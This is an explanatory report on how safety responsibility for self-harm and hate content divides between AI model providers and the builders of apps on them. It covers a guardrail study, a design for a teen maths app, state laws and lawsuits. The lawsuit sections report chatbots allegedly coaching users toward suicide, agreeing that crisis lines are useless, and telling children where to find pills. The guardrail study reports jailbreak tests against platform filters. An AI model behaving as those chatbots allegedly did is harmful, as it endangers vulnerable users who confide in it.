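These documents show what the companies recommend, but there is much less evidence about what builders do. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Lin and colleagues interviewed 18 people who build software on models trained by others, surveyed 86 more and compared their concerns with 874 reported AI incidents. They found that developers were generally well aware of safety concerns, but their practices were often inadequate, especially when preparing a project and choosing a model. Developers varied widely in how thoroughly they dealt with safety, partly because they had few concrete guidelines. Poor model documentation made the work harder.

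This fits the idea that many builders assume a model is safe when they choose it, but the study can't show how common that is among companies using an API. The researchers found most of their interviewees through Hugging Face, a site where people share downloadable models, and some of them worked on image recognition. They contacted 667 people there and interviewed 13. People who agree to an hour's interview about safety may care about it more than most. The study covered a wide range of concerns, including data leaks and bias, so its findings aren't specific to hate or self-harm.

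The *2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic catalogue of 30 prominent AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), found that nearly all of them depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. For 25 of the agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Companies may test their products and keep the results private, so this is evidence of limited disclosure more than of a lack of testing.

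Neither study counts how many apps run their own moderation for hate or self-harm, so neither directly measures how much apps rely on the provider. Researchers could measure this by searching apps' public code for calls to a moderation service, or by sending the same few messages to a large sample of finished products and to the underlying models, then comparing the replies.

### Reasons to rely on the provider

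A small company can't reproduce the work behind a provider's training. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians for its October 2025 update, and few companies that make study apps can afford to hire one. A builder who writes their own rules for crisis conversations without clinical advice could easily make the model's answers worse.

Extra filters also add delay, because the user has to wait for another check, and their false alarms accumulate. If an app uses three filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless messages, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block almost 3%. An app with 50,000 harmless messages a day would block nearly 1,500 of them.

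When one component acts on another's mistake, the result can be worse than a blocked message. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling their employer's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. The software looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines and sends everything to an outside service, which wrongly labels it a crisis. A second model then writes a crisis response, and the company ends up with a formal report about an employee who had a stressful week, even though each component did roughly what its maker intended.

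### A comparison of three platforms' filters

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, compares the filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms and offers some evidence on whether filters are worth adding. Palo Alto Networks is a security company that sells products for protecting AI systems, so it benefits if readers conclude that the built-in filters aren't enough.

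The researchers finished their tests before 10 March 2025. They used the same language model on every platform, turned on every safety filter and chose the strictest settings. They then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked before.

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked on the way in | Jailbreaks blocked on the way in | Answers to jailbreaks blocked on the way out |
|---|---|---|---|
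| 1 | 1 of 1,000 | 65 of 123 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 of 1,000 | 112 of 123 | 1 |
| 3 | 131 of 1,000 | 114 of 123 | 0 |

Platform 3 stopped two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Most of the harmless ones it blocked (95) were maths questions. A maths app would have been close to unusable on Platform 3 at the strictest setting, but the filter would hardly have affected it on Platform 2. Builders can't tell from a list of categories whether a filter will block this many harmless prompts.

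The numbers in the last column are low partly because in many cases the model refused the jailbreak by itself, which left the output filter nothing to block. This is a reason for builders to rely on the model's training. But Palo Alto Networks also found that when the model did write something harmful, the output filter sometimes let it through, so a builder can't count on the filter to catch whatever the model misses.

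The jailbreaks included requests for hate speech and extremist material, but the company gives no separate results for them. It also doesn't describe any tests using messages from people in distress. These people aren't trying to get around a filter, and blocking their messages would often be the wrong response, so the comparison is a poor guide to choosing a filter for self-harm. The figures are from early 2025, and all three platforms may have changed since.

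### Where the provider's training falls short

A blunt answer about medication doses may suit a nurse but endanger a depressed teenager, and the model receives the same words from both. Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* calls safety "a shared responsibility", describes the company's own safety features as "not failsafe" and treats builders as a second line of defence. If a builder adds no safeguards, the application relies entirely on Anthropic's.

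A provider can also change a model after a builder has tested an app with it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint, and warns that rules based on particular scores may need adjusting. If an app shows a helpline whenever the self-harm score passes 0.4, an upgrade could make the helpline appear far more or far less often.

Builders can have Anthropic's API retry a request on another Claude model when a classifier declines it, which makes it harder to predict which model will answer. In the simplest setting, Anthropic chooses the second model and may change its choice over time. Later messages in that conversation can go straight to the second model for about an hour. Someone whose chemistry question triggered the biology classifier might mention self-harm ten minutes later, and a model the builder has never tested would answer. Builders can avoid this by naming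 the fallback model themselves and testing it.

Switching models on purpose is a bigger change. Builders often do this, because a new model is cheaper or better at their main task, and it may take only one line of code. In the Oxford test of distress that emerges gradually, Claude Opus 5 did far better than GPT-5.5. A recipe app that switched from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-5.5 would look the same to its owner but could lose most of its support for a depressed user.

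### FoloToy's teddy bear

One of the clearest public examples of this arrangement failing is Kumma, a talking toy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of AI toys for children. The bear told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual fetishes in detail. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy took its toys off the market and resumed sales later that month, after what it described as a week of review and testing.

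These failures involved sexual and dangerous content, so they aren't evidence about how GPT-4o handled hate or self-harm. They do show what can happen when a builder's audience differs from the one the model was trained for. An adult who asks where people usually keep matches should get an answer, and an adult may discuss fetishes. GPT-4o may have been following its training fairly well in a product the training didn't suit.

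A standard filter would have caught only part of this. OpenAI's moderation endpoint has a category for sexual content, which would probably have flagged the worst conversations once the toy's software had transcribed them. But none of its 13 categories clearly covers telling a small child where to find matches. Somebody had to talk to the bear as a child would to find that problem, and a consumer group did so before FoloToy had fixed it.

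### American companies and Chinese open-weight models

Many American companies now build on open-weight models from China, mainly because they are cheap and capable. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer service agent relied heavily on the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which he described as fast and cheap. Airbnb also used about a dozen other models, including OpenAI's.

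Test results on the safety of these models are mixed. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The US government has an interest in discouraging Chinese AI, and the tests didn't cover supportive conversations or 2026 models. The results on hate described earlier show no clear divide between Chinese and American models.

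The country of origin may therefore matter less than how a company obtains the model. If Airbnb runs Qwen on its own computers, it has to do the monitoring itself, as it would with an American open-weight model. Airbnb is large enough to employ people to do this, and a customer service agent has a narrow job. A three-person startup that switches its companion app from an American API to downloaded Qwen weights saves money on every message but takes over all the monitoring that the API provider did.

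Such a company may also fine-tune the model, which can weaken its refusals. Anyone who chooses an open-weight model for its price should therefore also budget for a classifier, tests of each new version and someone to read what the classifier flags.

### A design for a small study app

Suppose two people run a maths app for pupils aged 14 to 18, built on OpenAI's API. Like the study app described earlier, it has 20,000 weekly users, about 30 of whom might show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in any week. The thresholds, error rates and times below are invented, but the approach would suit many small products.

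The builder starts with the system prompt, which states how old the users are so the model can apply its training for teenagers. It limits the conversation to maths, with an explicit exception for a pupil who may be in danger. It should also name a helpline for the country where the app operates, because the model might otherwise suggest an American one.

Before launch, the two founders write 100 test conversations. Forty involve self-harm, and in half of these the signs appear gradually among questions about homework. In another 20, a pupil asks for abusive content, such as a cruel rhyme about a classmate or a word problem built on a racist stereotype. The other 40 look alarming but are harmless. In one, a pupil complains that "this homework is killing me", and in another, a pupil needs help with a statistics exercise about suicide rates.

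They run each conversation five times through the finished app, with its prompt and filters in place, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. If none of the resulting 200 self-harm runs fails, the true failure rate for conversations like these is probably below about 1.5%. This follows from the rule of thumb that after $n$ independent trials with no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly $3/n$. Five runs of one conversation aren't fully independent, so the real limit is somewhat higher. Even at 1.5%, the app would give one of its 30 most vulnerable users a bad answer about every two weeks, so it needs other safeguards besides a good model.

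The app holds each answer until OpenAI's moderation scores arrive and then acts on them. This adds a short delay, which is acceptable when a pupil is waiting for help with fractions.

| What the check finds | What the app does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil states an intention to self-harm | Shows the model's answer, with helplines above it | Reads the conversation if the score is high |
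| Answer contains self-harm instructions | Replaces it with a supportive message written in advance | Reads it the same day |
| Pupil's message contains hate | Lets the model respond | Looks for repeated abuse once a week |
| Answer contains hate | Withholds it | Reads it the same day |
| The check fails | Tries again, then shows the answer | Investigates if it keeps happening |

In the first row, the app never blocks the pupil's message, because doing so could leave them with no reply. The last row is a compromise that suits a maths app, where almost every answer is harmless. A companion app should probably hold the answer instead. In either app, a permanent link to helplines on every page remains available if the check fails.

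False alarms make human review harder than it looks. Suppose at a low threshold the check flags 27 of the 30 pupils at risk, along with 1% of the other 19,970. That makes about 227 alerts a week, 200 of them false. Reviewing all the alerts at three minutes each would take more than 11 hours. At a higher threshold, the check might flag 24 of the 30 and 0.2% of the rest, making about 64 alerts, which would take about three hours to review.

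The founders can use both thresholds. Crossing the low one shows the pupil helplines, since seeing them unnecessarily does very little harm. Crossing the high one sends the conversation to a person. Three pupils would then see the helplines without anyone reading their messages, and another three would get only the model's reply. When OpenAI upgrades its moderation model, the founders need to rerun their test conversations and reset both thresholds.

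For every answer, the app records the model, the prompt version, the moderation scores and what the pupil saw. The founders need this record to tell whether a bad answer came from the model, their own instructions or a filter. The app keeps the full text only of flagged conversations and deletes it after a fixed period, because a teenager's messages about self-harm are very private.

The app also sends OpenAI a safety identifier for each pupil. OpenAI can't currently reverse a block on an individual identifier, so the founders need another way to help pupils it blocks by mistake.

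OpenAI recommends giving users an easy way to report problems and having a person monitor the reports. Here that could be a button beside each answer. A pupil might report an answer the filters missed, or tell the founders about a friend.

The two founders can't watch the app all night, so the supportive message should not suggest that someone is reading along, and pupils have to be able to reach the helplines without the founders' involvement. Before launch, the founders also need to agree with each school on a named adult to contact when a conversation looks serious, and to tell pupils that they may contact that adult.

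## Who is responsible under contracts and law

If a study app gives a suicidal pupil a bad answer, the builder's contract with the provider affects how the two companies divide the cost. The contract doesn't bind the pupil's family, who can sue either company or both.

### What providers' terms require and disclaim

The terms that the large providers published in 2025 left most of the work to the builder. OpenAI forbade tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Anthropic listed therapy and mental health among its high-risk uses, for which the builder had to have a qualified professional review content before it reached consumers and had to disclose the use of AI. The list did not cover general wellness advice, such as advice on sleep or stress. A suicidal person could use either a therapy bot or an app sold as a friend who listens. Without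 a clinician, the therapy bot would have broken Anthropic's terms, but the other app might not have.

The providers also differed on whether developers could build products for minors. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed this with extra safeguards. Google's Gemini API terms prohibited apps aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them, even though Google offered Gemini to younger users in its own products.

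Providers' standard terms supply the service "as is" and typically cap what the provider owes a customer at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a builder who spends $2,000 a month could recover at most about $24,000, however large the judgment against it. OpenAI's business terms also required customers to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sued over the customer's application. In return, providers protected builders mainly against copyright and similar claims.

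### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and some video game characters and voice assistants. The law clearly covers companion apps, but it is less clear whether it covers a maths tutoring bot that remembers its pupils and chats about their week.

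The law places the duties on the "operator", which it defines as whoever makes the platform available to a user in California. The operator of a third-party app is normally the builder. OpenAI could be an operator when it runs ChatGPT, but probably isn't when it only supplies a model through an API.

An operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of it. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

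The law doesn't require a separate classifier, so a builder might argue that the model's trained referrals are its protocol. That argument becomes harder to rely on from July 2027, when operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. An app that relies only on the model can't count its referrals unless it also records and checks the model's answers.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

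### New York and the newer state laws

New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires companies to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts. At the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, they must tell users that they aren't talking to a human. The law's definition of an AI companion is narrower in one respect, because it covers only systems that ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so an injured user has to sue under other laws.

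Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A builder with users across the United States will therefore have to meet several overlapping sets of rules, and the simplest way to do so is to apply the strictest everywhere.

### The European Union's division of duties

The EU's AI Act gives duties to both the company that makes a model and the company that builds an application on it. The maker of a general-purpose model must document it and give builders enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The model makers' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

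The builder is responsible for the finished system. Since August 2026 it has had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm, but it has no equivalent of California's crisis protocol. A builder who fine-tunes a model doesn't usually take over the model maker's duties. Commission guidance sets the threshold for that at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

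A separate EU directive on product liability may matter more to injured users. It applies through each country's legislation to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and medically recognised psychological harm as damage. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and neither can use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

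### The lawsuits against OpenAI

American courts are still working out how older law applies. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the August 2025 case described earlier, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT coached their son to kill himself. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death, arguing that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In its filing, quoted by the American think tank AEI, the company also said ChatGPT had repeatedly refused to answer many of his questions about self-harm.

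The number of helpline referrals is limited evidence of whether the chatbot responded well, because under OpenAI's own rules an answer can include a helpline and still be bad. A court would also need to look at what else the chatbot wrote.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, according to Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases, including Raine, for joint handling, National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the motion to group them discussed eight cases, of which only two involved minors, and the five people whose families brought wrongful death claims were between 16 and 48. Protections for teenagers alone would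 therefore not have covered most of those eight cases.

A June 2026 lawsuit shows how hard it is to decide how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user. Kristie Carrier alleges that her daughter Alice, who was 24, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, that OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review, and that ChatGPT agreed when Alice called crisis lines unhelpful. OpenAI responded that the version Alice used is no longer available and that it has kept improving how ChatGPT handles such conversations. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that Carrier wants a court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically. Granting that request would require the flat refusals that providers have spent years training their models to avoid.

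Mathias Habib died by suicide at 15. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family in a complaint over his death, ChatGPT drew him without prompting into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If so, a filter for self-harm instructions might have had nothing to block.

The Habib case was one of four private suits over harm to users filed on 14 October 2026. Eight states sued OpenAI the same day: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. A suit over deceptive marketing can avoid the difficulty of proving what caused one person's death. It also gives application builders a reason to be careful, since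 a builder who advertises an app as "safe for teens", relying on the provider's training, is making a safety claim of their own.

So far, the reported rulings in the OpenAI cases are procedural. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, because the related state cases wouldn't resolve all of its claims. That decision doesn't establish whether OpenAI is liable.

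### Character.AI in court and in bankruptcy

The most important ruling on chatbots and self-harm concerns Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of the case proceed, including the wrongful death claim, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true, and the parties settled in January 2026 before a jury could.

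According to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, becoming the first state to take a chatbot company to court. The suit relies on consumer protection and privacy law. Parts of the complaint that became public in October allege that in 2025 one chatbot advised a user worried about their weight to starve, and another suggested new places to cut to a user considering self-harm. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) notes that the surrounding circumstances are unclear and that the company has since restricted open-ended chats for minors. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour.

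Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, and it blamed high development costs for the filing (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). The court approved the auction rules on 4 November (Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits, but a state can usually continue to enforce its consumer laws. Forty attorneys general warned in the case that a buyer could reverse the restrictions on minors because the company had adopted them voluntarily (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)).

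### Gemini on a school Chromebook

In March 2026, the father of 36-year-old Jonathan Gavalas filed a wrongful death suit against Google over Gemini. Google responded that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

A second case began in November 2026. The parents of a 13-year-old, called Emma in the complaint, allege that Gemini diagnosed her with serious disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress. She used Gemini through Google Search's AI Mode on a school laptop. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the account of the family's lawyers, alleges that Google never alerted the school or her parents. By chance, the school's separate monitoring software was still sending alerts to a counsellor who had left nine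 months earlier, and the counsellor contacted the family.

Google said it was reviewing the claims and had built its long-standing crisis helpline messages into Search's AI features, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Штучний інтелект Google у американській школі спричинив кризу психічного здоров'я підлітка*. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case started in a California state court and has moved to federal court.

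One of the family's claims is under SB 243 and could test how far that law reaches. Google can argue that a search feature isn't a companion chatbot, and the family can answer that a child exchanging thousands of messages a month with it was using it as one. Google may also argue that the law doesn't protect Emma, because it defines an operator by its users in California and the family lives in North Carolina.

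### Product, speech and cause

Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Florida court rejected Character.AI's argument that this couldn't apply to its chatbot because software isn't a tangible good, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. The court treated the app as a product where the harm came from its design, but not where it came from the ideas or expression in it. A missing age check is plainly design, but it is much less clear whether a trained tendency to agree with users who feel hopeless is design or expression, and most of the claims about safety training depend on the answer.

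Defendants also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's output. The judge in Garcia's case was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. OpenAI now faces the same dispute in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment can't protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

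Whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech may decide claims over hateful content. American law protects most hateful speech unless it amounts to something like a threat, harassment or defamation, so people demeaned by a chatbot's racist posts will often have no claim against anyone. Providers' rules on hate go well beyond what US law requires of them.

Causation is probably the hardest part of a suicide case. A family usually has to show that the death wouldn't have happened without the chatbot's conduct, and that it was a foreseeable result. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which relieves others of responsibility, though there are exceptions. A long history of suicidal thoughts helps the company argue that the person might have died anyway. But if the user told the chatbot about that history, the danger was also more foreseeable.

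Under AB 316, another California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that another company was at fault.

Whether a builder can make its provider share the cost is mostly untested. The Florida court let Garcia pursue Google partly as the maker of a component, based on the allegation that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into Character.AI. A provider that only sells access through a public API has much less contact with the builder. It could compare itself to a company that sells steel to a carmaker, although AI providers, unlike steel companies, publish promises about how their models will treat suicidal users.

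### An invented companion app

Suppose a three-person Californian company sells Pebble, an AI friend for adults that runs on a provider's API. The company uses the system prompt to tell the model to be warm and loyal, and has added no moderation or helpline information. Over two months, a 24-year-old user in Fresno mentions sleeping badly, giving away belongings and finding crisis lines useless. Pebble agrees about the crisis lines. The user attempts suicide, survives with serious injuries and sues both the company and the provider.

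| Question | Pebble's company | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Probably liable: it is the operator and had no crisis protocol | Probably not the operator |
| Alleged design fault | Loyal persona, no helplines, no monitoring | Model accepted the user's reasons for avoiding help |
| Likely defence | The provider's model wrote the words | The persona changed the model, and the builder ignored safety advice |
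| Contract between them | May have to cover the provider's costs | Owes the builder a year's fees at most |

The companies could test their competing explanations by replaying the conversation with and without the system prompt that creates the Pebble persona. If the model agreed with the user in 60 of 100 runs with the prompt and 8 of 100 without it, both the prompt and the model would have contributed. The provider's own published results, like Anthropic's for Claude with and without its system prompt, might also help the user as evidence that a safer design was available and that either company could have used it.

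Suppose a jury finds both companies negligent, awards $4 million for pain and suffering, and assigns 75% of the fault to Pebble's company. In a California negligence case, each defendant pays only its own share of such damages, so the provider would owe $1 million and Pebble's company would owe $3 million, which it almost certainly doesn't have. The provider might then use a clause in its contract to demand its $1 million back from Pebble's company, though courts tend to read such clauses narrowly when they cover a company's own negligence.

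### Where the duty should fall

One argument for putting the duty on providers is that only they can retrain the model, and one improvement can help every app that uses it. Providers can also usually compensate injured users, which matters when a builder goes bankrupt.

On the other hand, the provider often doesn't know that a user is 13 or that the app calls itself a therapist. If it had to pay for every builder's mistakes, it might make its models refuse any message that sounded sad, or stop serving small companies. Providers of open-weight models would also object that they can't recall copies of their models.

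Builders choose the audience, the persona and the safeguards, and they profit from the relationship with the user. SB 243 sensibly puts a concrete duty on them, since they control the interface and can add a crisis banner at little cost. But a builder may not learn that an update has made the model worse at handling self-harm until a user is hurt. If builders were solely responsible, the provider that released the update would have little legal reason to fix the problem.

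Splitting the duty according to what each company controls fits the technology better. The provider would be responsible for the model's behaviour under ordinary instructions and for disclosing known weaknesses, and the builder would be responsible for its prompt, fine-tuning and crisis arrangements. But an injured user may have to prove which part failed even though the companies hold all the records. Making each company liable for the full amount, and letting them settle their shares afterwards, would solve that problem for the user. It would also give a provider a good reason to check what a companion app has added before selling it access.
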